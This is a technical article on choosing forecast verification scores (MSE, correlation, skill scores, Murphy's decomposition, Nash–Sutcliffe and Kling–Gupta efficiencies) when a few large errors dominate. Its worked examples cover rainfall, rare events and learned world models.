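# Choosing forecast verification metrics when rare large errors dominate

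## Forecasts, errors and learned world models

Forecast verification means scoring forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Most of its methods come from meteorology, where the usual starting point is Finley's 1884 paper on tornado forecasts in the United States. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in their 2012 handbook, *Forecast Verification*, that the same methods also suit economic forecasts, medical tests and estimates of the size of an oil field, where the practice is mostly called "evaluation".

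Common scores can disagree about which of two forecasters is better, and the disagreement can be wide when a forecaster is nearly right most of the time but badly wrong on a few occasions. The forecaster may be a learned world model, which is trained on data to predict how the state of an environment will change. Engineers use such models to choose a robot's actions and to replace some of its physical trials, so a poorly chosen score can lead to a poor decision about the robot.

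### Pairs, errors and the basic scores

The raw material is a set of forecast-outcome pairs. The error of a pair is the forecast minus the outcome. Here are five invented days of rainfall forecasts, in millimetres:

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | −10 |

Write x for a forecast, y for an outcome, n for the number of pairs, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. The simplest summary is the bias, the average forecast minus the average outcome:

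Bias = x̄ − ȳ = 4 − 6 = −2 mm

Positive and negative errors cancel in the bias, so a bad forecaster can have a bias of zero. The mean absolute error (MAE) avoids this by averaging the sizes of the errors. The mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares, and its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the forecast (millimetres).

MAE = (1/n) Σ |x − y| = (1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 10) / 5 = 2.4 mm

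MSE = (1/n) Σ (x − y)² = (1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 100) / 5 = 20.4 mm²

RMSE = √20.4 ≈ 4.5 mm

The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and they are equal only when every error has the same size. In a sample of ten temperature forecasts that the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses for teaching, the MAE is 2.8 °C and the RMSE is 3.2 °C. The two are close because the errors are fairly similar in size. In the rainfall example, the RMSE is nearly twice the MAE because day 5 accounts for 100 of the 102 units of squared error.

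Correlation (Pearson's coefficient, r) is a different sort of quantity. It measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope and offset:

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)² ] = 29 / √(10 × 130) ≈ 0.80

The correlation coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1. If the forecaster had doubled every forecast and added 50 mm, r would still be 0.80, even though the forecasts would run from 54 to 62 mm in a week when the wettest day had 16 mm.

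None of these numbers shows whether the forecasting was hard. For that one needs a reference forecast, some simple rule that anybody could follow. Meteorologists mostly take the long-run average, which they call climatology, or "no change since the last observation", which they call persistence. The skill score is the fraction of the way from the reference forecast to perfection that the forecaster has covered. Since a perfect MSE is zero, the version built on MSE reduces to:

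Skill = 1 − MSE / MSE of the reference forecast

If the long-run average for this place is 4 mm, a reference forecast of 4 mm every day has errors of +2, 0, +1, −1 and −12, and its MSE is 30. The skill is 1 − 20.4/30 = 0.32. A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the reference did better. Any other score can replace MSE in the formula; with MAE, the same forecasts have a skill of 0.25.

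The choice of reference forecast also affects the result. If the evaluator had used the average of these five days, 6 mm, as the reference, its MSE would have been 26 and the skill 0.22. Brown, Fowler and colleagues warn in *Verification of Continuous Forecasts*, a set of training slides, that a reference computed from the sample usually makes the forecaster look worse than one computed from a long record. The sample average has the lowest MSE of any constant forecast for those outcomes, but nobody knew that average beforehand. They advise always asking which average the evaluator used.

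Correlation and the MSE skill score are algebraically related but not interchangeable. Probabilistic forecasts need their own scores, such as the CRPS.

### Events, and why a reference forecast is necessary

Often the exact amount matters less than whether it crosses a threshold fixed in advance, such as 10 mm of rain in a day. An outcome that crosses the threshold is called an event. Each pair of forecast and outcome is a hit if the forecaster predicted an event and it happened, a miss if an event happened without a prediction, a false alarm if the forecaster predicted an event that did not happen, and a correct negative if there was neither a prediction nor an event. Day 5 is a miss and the other four days are correct negatives.

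Finley's tornado forecasts have exactly this form. Between March and May 1884 he made 2,803 forecasts for 18 districts east of the Rockies, with 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. He was correct 96.6% of the time, but Jolliffe and Stephenson calculate that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, without warning of a single tornado. Much of the published argument that followed Finley's paper was about this problem, and it is still the best short case for comparing a forecaster with a reference forecast. It also shows why the choice of score matters. When events are rare, the fraction correct depends almost entirely on the quiet cases, so a skill score based on it would rank a constant forecast of "no tornado" above Finley's forecasts.

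### Association, accuracy, skill and value

The vocabulary for sorting all this out is largely the work of the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things that people mean by the word "good". A forecast can agree with what the forecaster really believed (consistency), it can agree with what happened (quality), and it can leave the person who acts on it better off (value). Quality in turn has several attributes. The Joint Working Group lists nine from Murphy's work, and the basic scores address four of them:

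| Attribute | Meaning | Score | Five-day example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Gap between average forecast and average outcome | Bias | −2 mm |
| Association | Strength of the straight-line relationship | Correlation | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | Closeness of individual forecasts to outcomes | MAE, MSE, RMSE | 2.4 mm, 20.4 mm², 4.5 mm |
| Skill | Accuracy relative to a reference forecast | Skill score | 0.32 |

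The glossary of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center, the US agency that forecasts solar storms, also distinguishes association from accuracy, pairing association with correlation and accuracy with mean squared error (MSE). A report that calls a model "accurate" because its correlation is 0.80 therefore confuses the two, even if the model is good. Accuracy also depends on how difficult the cases were to forecast, so a forecaster in a calm climate can have a small MSE and no skill.

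Value is missing from the table because no score computed from the pairs alone can measure it. It depends on what the user would have done without the forecast, and at what cost. In the five-day example, a lock-keeper who closes a flood gate only when the forecast is 10 mm or more would leave it open all week, including on the day of the 16 mm, just as with no forecast at all. The forecasts had positive skill but no value to the keeper. The Joint Working Group describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts every one in the wrong place. Most standard scores would be poor, yet a forecaster writing a public warning could find the prediction very useful. Its other example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality and hardly any value.

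Better forecast quality often brings more value, but Murphy cautioned that the relationship is nonlinear, and that value may sometimes even fall as quality rises, unless one treats the several attributes of quality separately. An evaluator who reduces quality to one number can therefore choose the forecasts that are worse for the user. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, a guide for people who test weather models, says that one or two attributes are usually not enough to understand how good a forecast is.

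### What a learned world model is

Researchers disagree on what counts as a "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the term broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. This includes passive models, which learn regularities from observation alone, and action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also treats actions as optional. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires a model to capture how a robotic or embodied system evolves under actions, so generating plausible video is not enough to qualify.

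The broad sense is more convenient for verification because the same scores apply wherever a prediction can be compared with a later outcome. However, the three main uses differ in what counts as a prediction-outcome pair.

**Weather forecasting.** A learned weather model estimates p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ), the probability of the atmosphere's next state given its current state. *TerraNova* (2026) states that data-driven systems now rival the physics-based models that weather services run, at a fraction of the running cost. The paper's own model is broader and combines environmental fields with administrative records and features derived from images. A weather model takes no actions and its forecasts don't change the weather, so in principle every forecast can eventually be paired with an outcome.

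A world model used for planning takes the agent's action aₜ as well as the state sₜ and estimates p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), often together with the reward that follows. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the idea to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. A planner typically proposes several action sequences, runs each through the model, compares the predicted results and carries out the most promising one. According to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), PlaNet learned a compact model of dynamics from camera pixels and planned with it while acting. Dreamer, a related system, improved its behaviour using trajectories simulated in its learned model.

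When a planner uses such a model to compare actions, most of the predictions remain unscored, because outcomes are observed only for the actions that the agent carries out. Some models also do not predict the whole scene. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned to predict only the quantities that planning requires, so it produces no predicted picture to compare with a real one.

**Simulated trials of a robot policy.** A policy is a rule that maps a robot's task and what it has observed to its next action. Testing a policy on real hardware is slow, and Zhu notes that real environments may not allow cheap trials that can be reset and repeated. The alternative is to use the world model as a learned simulator. The policy picks an action, the model predicts what the robot would observe next, and the policy responds to that prediction, until the task ends. Because each prediction becomes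 the input to the next, small errors can build up, and Zidan and colleagues list this compounding among the field's persistent problems. The evaluator can pair predicted observations with real ones, or the policy's success rate in the simulator with its success rate on the robot. A model that predicts observations well could still give a misleading success rate.

### Three kinds of rare large error

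Rare large errors can arise in at least three ways, which MSE does not distinguish. The forecaster may miss a rare event, as on day 5, or raise a false alarm in a quiet case. Or the forecast may have been fine and the recorded outcome wrong, because a gauge jammed, a sensor dropped out or somebody mislabelled a robot trial. The table below changes only day 5 of the example and uses the same reference forecast of 4 mm throughout.

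| Day 5 | Forecast | Outcome | MAE | MSE | Correlation | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed event | 6 | 16 | 2.4 | 20.4 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| False alarm | 16 | 6 | 2.4 | 20.4 | 0.80 | −9.2 |
| Faulty gauge, as recorded | 6 | 16 | 2.4 | 20.4 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Faulty gauge, corrected | 6 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The missed event and the false alarm have the same MAE, MSE and correlation, because these scores do not change when forecasts and outcomes are swapped, and here each week's forecasts are the other week's outcomes. Only the skill score separates them, and the difference is large. In the week of the false alarm nothing unusual happened, so the reference forecast of 4 mm every day had an MSE of 2, compared with the forecaster's 20.4. In the week of the missed event the reference forecast missed it too, so the skill score treats the miss as the lesser failure. That ranking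 may be wrong for a town that flooded, where the miss would probably matter more.

No score in the table can distinguish a missed event from a faulty gauge, because the recorded pairs are identical. Telling them apart requires checking the instrument or independent data. Finley's data had a version of this problem. His forecasts covered whole districts, but a tornado counted only if one of some 800 reporting stations saw a funnel cloud, so a correct warning could be scored as a false alarm if the tornado was far from any station. The Joint Working Group acknowledges that verifiers usually ignore observation errors, and thinks they can do so when those errors are much smaller than the forecast errors. This justification is weakest when a few cases dominate, because a single bad reading may produce the largest apparent forecast error in the set.

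Discarding the extreme cases would be a mistake. Jolliffe and Stephenson want a data set to include some so that it covers the range of what can happen, but they concede that a few can unduly influence a skill score and hide how good the ordinary forecasts are. Anyone judging a forecaster or a world model on such data must therefore choose a score and decide whether a disagreement between scores should change what they report.

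## How correlation, mean squared error and skill scores are related, and when they disagree

In the rainfall example, the correlation was 0.80, but the skill against the average of the same five days was only 0.22. Murphy (1988) showed that this skill score equals the squared correlation minus two penalties, one for forecasts that vary too much or too little and one for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. When correlation and skill rank two forecasters differently, the penalties show which fault is responsible and often whether a user could correct it.

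### Murphy's decomposition

The derivation needs two further quantities, the standard deviation of the forecasts, s_f, and the standard deviation of the outcomes, s_o. Each is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Start by splitting every error into a part that is the same in all cases and a part that varies:

x − y = (x̄ − ȳ) + [(x − x̄) − (y − ȳ)]

Now square both sides and average over all the pairs. The product of the constant part and the varying part averages to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. The constant part leaves the squared bias. The varying part leaves s_f² plus s_o² minus twice the covariance, and the covariance equals r × s_f × s_o by the definition of correlation. So:

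MSE = bias² + s_f² + s_o² − 2 r s_f s_o

Take the sample mean as the reference forecast. Its MSE is s_o², because its errors are just the outcomes' distances from their own mean. Substituting into the skill formula gives:

Skill = 1 − MSE / s_o² = 2r(s_f/s_o) − (s_f/s_o)² − (bias/s_o)²

Adding and subtracting r² turns the first two terms into a square:

Skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − (bias/s_o)²

For the five days of rainfall, r² is 0.647 and s_f/s_o is 0.277, meaning the forecasts varied about a quarter as much as the rain. The formula gives 0.647 − 0.278 − 0.154 = 0.215, which matches, after rounding, the 0.22 calculated directly.

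The identity is exact only if the standard deviations have n in the denominator. *Appendix C Verification Measures*, in the manual for the widely used verification package METplus, gives the same expression for MSE but uses n − 1 in the standard deviations. For the five rainfall days, that would give 24.5 mm² instead of 20.4 mm². With a thousand cases, the difference hardly matters.

### What each term means

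The last term, (bias/s_o)², is the unconditional bias. It compares the average error with the spread of the outcomes, so an average error of 2 mm lowers skill less where rainfall varies a lot than where it barely changes.

Murphy calls (r − s_f/s_o)² the conditional bias. The best straight line for predicting outcomes from forecasts has slope r × s_o/s_f, and the conditional bias is zero exactly when that slope is 1. A slope above 1 means the forecasts understated differences in rainfall, because each extra millimetre in the forecast went with more than a millimetre of extra rain. A slope below 1 means the forecasts exaggerated those differences.

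The remaining term, r², is the skill the forecasts would have after the best linear rescaling. Replacing every forecast x with a + bx changes the forecasts' mean and spread but not r² (unless b is zero, which makes every forecast the same). A user can therefore set b = r × s_o/s_f, which removes the conditional bias, and then choose a so that the average forecast equals the average outcome. Both penalties are then zero. Since neither can be negative, r² is the highest skill that linear rescaling can achieve, which is why meteorologists call the squared correlation potential skill.

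For the rainfall forecasts, the best rescaling is 2.9x − 5.6, which raises the skill from 0.22 to 0.65. It reduces the error on the wet day from 10 mm to 4.2 mm but increases the errors on the four ordinary days from 1, 0, 1 and 0 mm to 1.1, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.9 mm, so the MAE rises from 2.4 to 2.8 mm. "Potential" here means potential for a lower MSE, and when one large error dominates the MSE, the rescaling mostly improves the forecast for that one case.

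Three other qualifications apply to r² as potential skill:

- Squaring hides the sign. A forecaster with a correlation of −0.8 has a potential skill of 0.64, but only for a user willing to turn every forecast upside down.
- Somebody has to know a and b before the next forecast arrives. A user must estimate them from past cases, and they may be unreliable when those cases include few events.
- A straight line may be the wrong repair. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) replaces it with any curve that never decreases, so that only the order of the forecasts matters. In its example a regression fitted to the mean and another fitted to the median put the cases in the same order, and their scores for discrimination (how well a forecaster separates cases with different outcomes) were therefore identical. A forecaster whose numbers follow the outcomes along a curve can have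 more to offer than r² suggests.

The decomposition also explains why, unless r is 1, the forecasts with the best MSE vary less than the observations. For a given r, skill is highest when s_f = r × s_o. Forecasts with no bias and realistic spread, s_f = s_o, have a skill of 2r − 1. *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* (2011) reports the same linear relationship for models whose mean and variability match the observations. With r = 0.5, these realistic forecasts have zero skill, while the same forecasts damped to half the variability have a skill of 0.25. Someone who needs realistic variability, for instance from a simulator, should not choose a model by MSE alone.

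### Anomaly correlation

Before correlating forecast and observed temperatures or pressures over a whole year, weather forecasters usually subtract the long-run average for the place and time of year from both. Otherwise, a forecaster who knew only the calendar would get a high correlation, because summer is warmer than winter. The differences are called anomalies, and their correlation is the anomaly correlation coefficient. It has two versions that are easy to confuse. The centred version also subtracts the average anomaly of the sample, as Pearson's coefficient does, and the uncentred version does not.

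Removing the seasonal cycle makes correlation a harder test, but does not make it sensitive to scale. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, split the MSE skill score against historical climatology into the anomaly correlation, the two biases, and a term for the difference between the historical and sample averages. They concluded that the squared anomaly correlation measures potential rather than actual skill.

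They then applied the decomposition to a small sample of an American model's forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns, one to ten days ahead. After about four days, actual skill was considerably lower than potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. The model kept forecasting distinct weather features at lead times when they were no longer predictable. Anomaly correlation alone would not have shown most of this gap.

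### Three forecasts of ten rare events

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 cases have an outcome of 0 and the other ten are events of size 10. Three forecasters predict 0 whenever nothing happens and differ only in their forecasts of the events. M misses half of the events, D understates their size, and E exaggerates it. An alarm sounds if the forecast is 5 or more.

| Forecast | Prediction at the ten events | r | MSE | Skill | Events detected |
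|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10 at five, 0 at five | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 5 |
| D | 3 at all ten | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 |
| E | 20 at all ten | 1 | 1.00 | −0.01 | 10 |

D and E tie on correlation, and M is last. On MSE and skill, D is narrowly ahead of M, and E is far behind. On the alarm, E is first and D is last. E identified every event and raised no false alarm, yet its MSE was 1.00 and its skill was −0.01, the same as a forecast of 0 in all 1,000 cases would have scored.

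Murphy's terms account for the differences (each figure is rounded separately):

| Forecast | r² (potential skill) | Conditional bias | Unconditional bias | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.497 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.495 |
| D | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| E | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.010 | −0.010 |

D and E lose skill only because their scale is wrong. Multiplying D by 10/3 or halving E would make either forecast perfect. A user who cannot alter the forecasts could get the same alarms from D by lowering the threshold from 5 to 2. These corrections assume that the user has seen enough earlier events to learn the right factor. One event is enough here because D always predicts 3 for a 10, but real forecasters are less consistent.

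M has a different defect, which rescaling barely reduces. The best linear rescaling leaves its predictions at the five detected events at 10 and raises every prediction of 0 to 0.05, which lowers the MSE only from 0.500 to 0.497. A nonlinear rescaling would do no better, because M predicted 0 both at the five missed events and in the 990 quiet cases, and any rule that uses only M's forecasts must give all 995 the same prediction. Finding the missed events would require new information, such as data from another instrument, or a better model.

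D is clearly better than M for someone who will rescale the forecasts, and correlation is the score to look at. M is better for someone who will feed the numbers into an alarm with a fixed threshold, but neither correlation nor MSE shows this. The skill scores of 0.49 and 0.51 make the two look about equally good, which is true for hardly any actual use. The MSE ranking is also fragile, since one more hit would have cut M's MSE to 0.40 and put M ahead. How much the missed events matter depends on the losses they cause.

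### When MSE and its skill score can disagree

On one data set with one reference forecast, MSE and the MSE skill score always rank forecasts the same way. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's MSE to the reference's MSE. Because the reference's MSE is a fixed positive number, a lower MSE always gives a higher skill score. Reporting both adds information about how hard the cases were, but not about which forecaster did better.

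Changing the reference doesn't change the ranking of the three forecasts, but it can change their skill scores considerably. The next table gives their skill against other references. The accuracy of persistence depends on whether the ten events are scattered or consecutive.

| Reference | Its MSE | M | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Persistence, events scattered | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
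| Persistence, events consecutive | 0.20 | −1.50 | −1.45 | −4.00 |

A persistence forecast makes two errors for each scattered event, first by missing it and then by predicting a repeat. When the events are consecutive, it makes errors only at the start and end of the run. D's forecasts are the same in all three rows, but a report could give their skill as either 0.76 or −1.45.

When the reference forecast is a long-run average c, the denominator of the skill score is its MSE on the sample, s_o² + (ȳ − c)². In the rainfall example this is 26 + (6 − 4)² = 30, which raises the skill from 0.22 to 0.32. The further the sample mean is from the long-run average, the easier the reference is to beat, so a forecaster can look skilful in an unusual year just by knowing that the year would be unusual. Whether this knowledge deserves credit depends on whether the user also had it.

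Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, starts from the generally accepted rule that the reference should be the most accurate of the naive methods. If the mean and the variance s_o² are stable and successive outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the MSE of climatology is s_o² and that of persistence is 2(1 − ρ)s_o², so persistence is more accurate when ρ exceeds 0.5. A weighted mixture, ρ times the last outcome plus (1 − ρ) times the long-run average, has an MSE of (1 − ρ²)s_o², which is never worse than either. Murphy noted that meteorologists had known this for some 30 years but had mostly ignored it in verification. He expected the skill scores of many operational forecasts to fall if people used the mixture as the reference. When the events are consecutive, the mixture's MSE is 0.19 and D's skill drops from −1.45 to −1.58.

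Even the ranking of forecasters can change across different data sets. For example, suppose two forecasters, P and Q, both predict the flow of a small river and a large one. The reference MSE is 1 for the small river and 100 for the large one.

| Forecaster | MSE, small river | MSE, large river | Average MSE | Skill, small river | Skill, large river | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
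| P | 0.5 | 50 | 25.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.1 | 60 | 30.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

P has the better average MSE and Q has the better average skill. The large river almost entirely determines the average MSE, whereas the average skill divides each river's errors by that river's own variability. Both averages are valid, but anyone who averages over rivers, seasons or robot tasks is choosing a weighting, even if unintentionally.

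Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that the skill score measures progress towards a perfect forecast, which no forecaster can achieve because observations of the starting conditions always contain errors. A skill of 0.5 may therefore be close to the best possible in one setting and poor in another. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the forecaster's score and the reference's score, partly because the ratio can be biased in small samples. However, the difference keeps the original units, which makes it harder to compare forecasts across applications such as rivers and robots. Reporting the reference's score alongside the skill score would let readers calculate the difference as well.

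### The Nash–Sutcliffe and Kling–Gupta efficiencies

Hydrologists call the MSE skill score the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) when the reference is the sample mean. Nash and Sutcliffe introduced it in a 1970 paper. The NSE values of M, D and E are therefore 0.49, 0.51 and −0.01.

Very different faults can produce the same NSE value. *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses* (2020) corrupted a flow record in 20 steps of increasing error, separately for bias, variability and correlation. The NSE fell to about 0.80 after three steps of correlation error, ten of variability error or sixteen of bias. In practice, the faults often occur together. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) varies the mean, spread and correlation of forecasts independently but notes that in many situations they change together. In D and E, for example,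 one wrong multiplier produces both biases.

Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, were worried about tuning models to maximise NSE. As shown above, the best value of s_f/s_o is then r, not 1, so the tuned model will tend to understate the variability of the river's flow. They also pointed out that there are two regression lines. The slope of outcomes against forecasts is relevant to a forecaster who wants to know what flow to expect given a prediction. The slope of forecasts against outcomes is relevant to the question "If a flood occurs, can we forecast (simulate) it?" For M the slopes are 0.995 and 0.5, so M looks almost unbiased to somebody reading its forecasts, even though those forecasts rise on average only half as much as the outcomes. Tuning on NSE pushes the first slope towards 1 and lets the second fall to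 r².

Their alternative, the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), measures the distance from the point where correlation, spread and mean are all perfect:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (s_f/s_o − 1)² + (x̄/ȳ − 1)²]

The paper tests whether KGE helps by calibrating a simple rainfall-runoff model to 49 Austrian river basins, once with NSE and once with KGE. The correlations were nearly the same. Tuning on NSE brought the simulated spread within 10% of the observed spread in only 18% of the basins, while tuning on KGE did so in all of them. The paper's clearest real example of the measures disagreeing is the Zaya River. Switching from NSE to KGE there changed the correlation from 0.714 to 0.733, the spread ratio from 0.871 to 1.026 and the ratio of means from 1.019 to 1.001. All three moved closer to their ideal value of 1, but the NSE fell from 0.484 to 0.452.

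KGE has its own peculiarities, which the three rare-event forecasts bring out:

| Forecast | r | s_f/s_o | x̄/ȳ | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| D | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| E | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −0.01 | −0.41 |

D scores slightly higher than M on NSE but much lower on KGE. D's only fault is a multiplier of 0.3, but KGE counts it twice, in the spread and in the mean. A KGE of zero has no special meaning either. A constant forecast of the sample mean has no defined correlation, but if the correlation is set to zero, its KGE is 1 − √2, or about −0.41, the same as E's. Because KGE divides by the average outcome, it also breaks down for quantities that average near zero, and it gives different values for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

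Gupta and colleagues let users weight the three parts differently and wrote that an improved measure was not their main purpose. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* goes further, arguing that a composite score is subjective and has no meaning of its own even when its parts do. It recommends splitting the MSE into parts that people can interpret, and does so for three streamflow models at 1,021 gauges across the contiguous United States. This seems the sounder advice, and anyone who has computed a KGE already has the correlation, the spread ratio and the ratio of means to report.

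### Information and noise

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has had the same problem with learned weather models, whose forecasts are often smoother than the real atmosphere. In an ECMWF technical memorandum, *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, Bonavita and Geer (2025) object that RMSE, anomaly correlation and similar scores mix the effects of bias with forecast uncertainty. They want to separate reliability from resolution, the ability to tell different outcomes apart. Later calibration can correct reliability, but they say no post-processing can improve resolution.

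Their method, adapted from a 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues, is geometric. Treat the forecast anomalies at all locations as one long arrow and the true anomalies as another. The anomaly correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. Now drop a perpendicular from the tip of the forecast arrow onto the line of the true one. The length along the true arrow, as a fraction of the true arrow's own length, is the forecast information:

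FI = (s_f/s_o) × r

A perfect forecast has an FI of 1. The shortfall or excess along the true arrow is the information error, |1 − FI| × s_o, and the part at right angles is the noise error, s_f × √(1 − r²). By Pythagoras, their squares add up to the MSE with the bias removed. Damping a forecast lowers the noise error and usually raises the information error, so checking both errors can show when a lower RMSE has come only from smoothing.

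Bonavita and Geer used RMSE and information error to compare GraphCast, a learned weather model, with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025. GraphCast had the lower RMSE for large-scale pressure patterns about 5 km up, and the information error also showed an advantage of around 12 hours of lead time. GraphCast had the lower RMSE for temperature near the ground too, but the information error of ECMWF's forecasts was comparable or better. They attribute much of GraphCast's advantage near the surface, in anomaly correlation as well as RMSE, to its reduced variability. Multiplying a forecast by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation, but smoothing can raise it by removing small, unpredictable features and leaving the predictable ones.

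The diagnosis is useful, but the information score does not measure only what a forecaster knows, because it also changes with the scale of the forecasts. The FI is 0.5 for M, 0.3 for D and 2 for E. Multiplying D by 10/3 raises its FI to 1 without adding any knowledge, although by the memorandum's definition post-processing should not improve resolution. The problem is more serious if M's forecasts are doubled. M would then predict 20 at five events and 0 at the other five, which would raise its MSE to 1.0 but reduce its information error to exactly zero.

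This affects one of the memorandum's main findings. ECMWF runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts, one from the best estimate of the current weather and 50 with small perturbations. Ten days ahead, the ensemble average had an anomaly correlation above 0.7, against about 0.6 for the unperturbed forecast. But the unperturbed forecast had more information (626 m²/s² against 549), and Bonavita and Geer conclude that it has the higher fundamental skill. This measure of information is the forecast's variability times its correlation, so rescaling the forecast changes it. Multiplying the ensemble average's anomalies by about 4/3 would give it the same variability as the unperturbed forecast and raise its information to around 730. The squared correlation is still the better guide to what calibration cannot change, at least when the calibration is linear.

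Bonavita and Geer recommend using their scores alongside other metrics. They acknowledge that both scores respond to systematic errors, that averaging over many forecasts makes the decomposition only approximate, and that using ECMWF's own analysis as the truth can mislead. They say forecast users care most about the total error, while developers need to know whether a new model contains more information or is only better calibrated. Physics-based models are usually calibrated in a separate step after the forecast. A learned model trained to minimise MSE is calibrated during training, so its published RMSE already includes the benefit of damping. Comparing its RMSE with that of an uncalibrated physics-based model therefore favours the learned model. Developers could remove this advantage by calibrating both models on the same past data before scoring them.

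## Measuring how much of a score rests on a few cases

Even a fair comparison can depend on very few cases. In the example with ten rare events, D's narrow lead over M on MSE disappears if the evaluator leaves out one of the five events that M missed.

In a more extreme example, a fourth forecaster, G, is exact in 999 of the same 1,000 cases, including all ten events, but predicts 30 in one quiet case. That error alone gives G an MSE of 900/1,000 = 0.9, a skill of 0.09 and a correlation of 0.72. Without it, all three scores would be perfect. A user of G would get a flawless forecast on almost every day and a very large error once in a long while, and none of the three scores shows this.

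### Checks on the errors

Start by sorting the cases by squared error and working out what share of the total belongs to the worst 1%. For normally distributed errors it is about 8%. Next, delete the worst case and recalculate the score. Then compute the effective number of cases, where e is the error of a case:

n_eff = (Σe²)² / Σe⁴

If all n errors have the same size, n_eff equals n. If k errors have the same size and the rest are zero, it equals k. For normal errors, n_eff is about n/3. The five days of rainfall, with errors of 1, 0, −1, 0 and −10 mm, give n_eff = 102²/10,002 = 1.04.

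| Errors in 1,000 cases | Squared error in worst 1% | Change in MSE without worst case | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | −1% | 333 |
| M | 100% | −20% | 5 |
| D | 100% | −10% | 10 |
| E | 100% | −10% | 10 |
| G | 100% | −100% | 1 |

Readers who have only the published MAE and RMSE can roughly check whether a few large errors dominate the score by dividing the RMSE by the MAE. Casati's (2009) training slides, *Verification of continuous predictands*, link an RMSE far above the MAE to large outliers. The ratio is 1.25 for normal errors, 14 for M and 32 for G.

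Correlation and skill can also depend on a case with no error. Suppose that in 999 cases the forecasts and outcomes are unrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, and that in one more case both equal 50. The correlation is 0.71 and the skill is 0.43, but without the last case they are 0 and −1. The errors pass every check in the table because that case has an error of zero. For these two scores, the evaluator should delete each case in turn, including those with no error, and look for the largest change in the score.

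### The standard error of MSE

The effective number of cases also determines how much the MSE is likely to vary from one sample to another. Since the MSE is an average of squared errors, its variance for n independent cases is the variance of e² divided by n. The variance of e² is the mean of e⁴ minus MSE². Define κ as the mean of e⁴ divided by MSE², which makes the variance of e² equal to (κ − 1) × MSE². Dividing by n, taking the square root and dividing by the MSE gives:

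Relative standard error of MSE = √[(κ − 1)/n] = √(1/n_eff − 1/n)

The two forms are equal because κ = n/n_eff. For normal errors κ is 3, so 1,000 cases give a relative standard error of 4.5%. For M, κ is 200 and the relative standard error is about 45%, so its MSE of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.22. M would need about 100,000 cases to match the precision that normal errors give with 1,000.

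For G the formula gives a relative standard error of 100%. Because n_eff is never below 1, the formula cannot give a higher value, even if the MSE is more uncertain than that. If the sample had not included G's bad case, both the MSE and its estimated standard error would have been zero.

Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw n cases at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times to see how much the score varies. A resample of G's cases omits the bad one with probability (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%, and then has an MSE of zero. Another 37% of resamples contain the bad case once and have an MSE of about 0.9. The rest contain it two or more times and have an MSE of 1.8 or higher. The bootstrap can show that G's score depends on one case, but it provides no information about failures other than the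 one in the sample.

### When errors have very heavy tails

The formula assumes that e⁴ has a finite long-run average, which may be false when very large errors are not rare enough. Suppose the probability of an error larger than t falls in proportion to t^(−α) for large t, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

- With α above 4, the formula works in large samples.
- With α between 2 and 4, the MSE has a true value but e² has infinite variance. The sample κ tends to keep growing as new record errors arrive.
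- With α at 2 or below, even the true MSE is infinite, and the sample MSE tends to rise as data accumulate. The MAE still has a finite true value if α is above 1.

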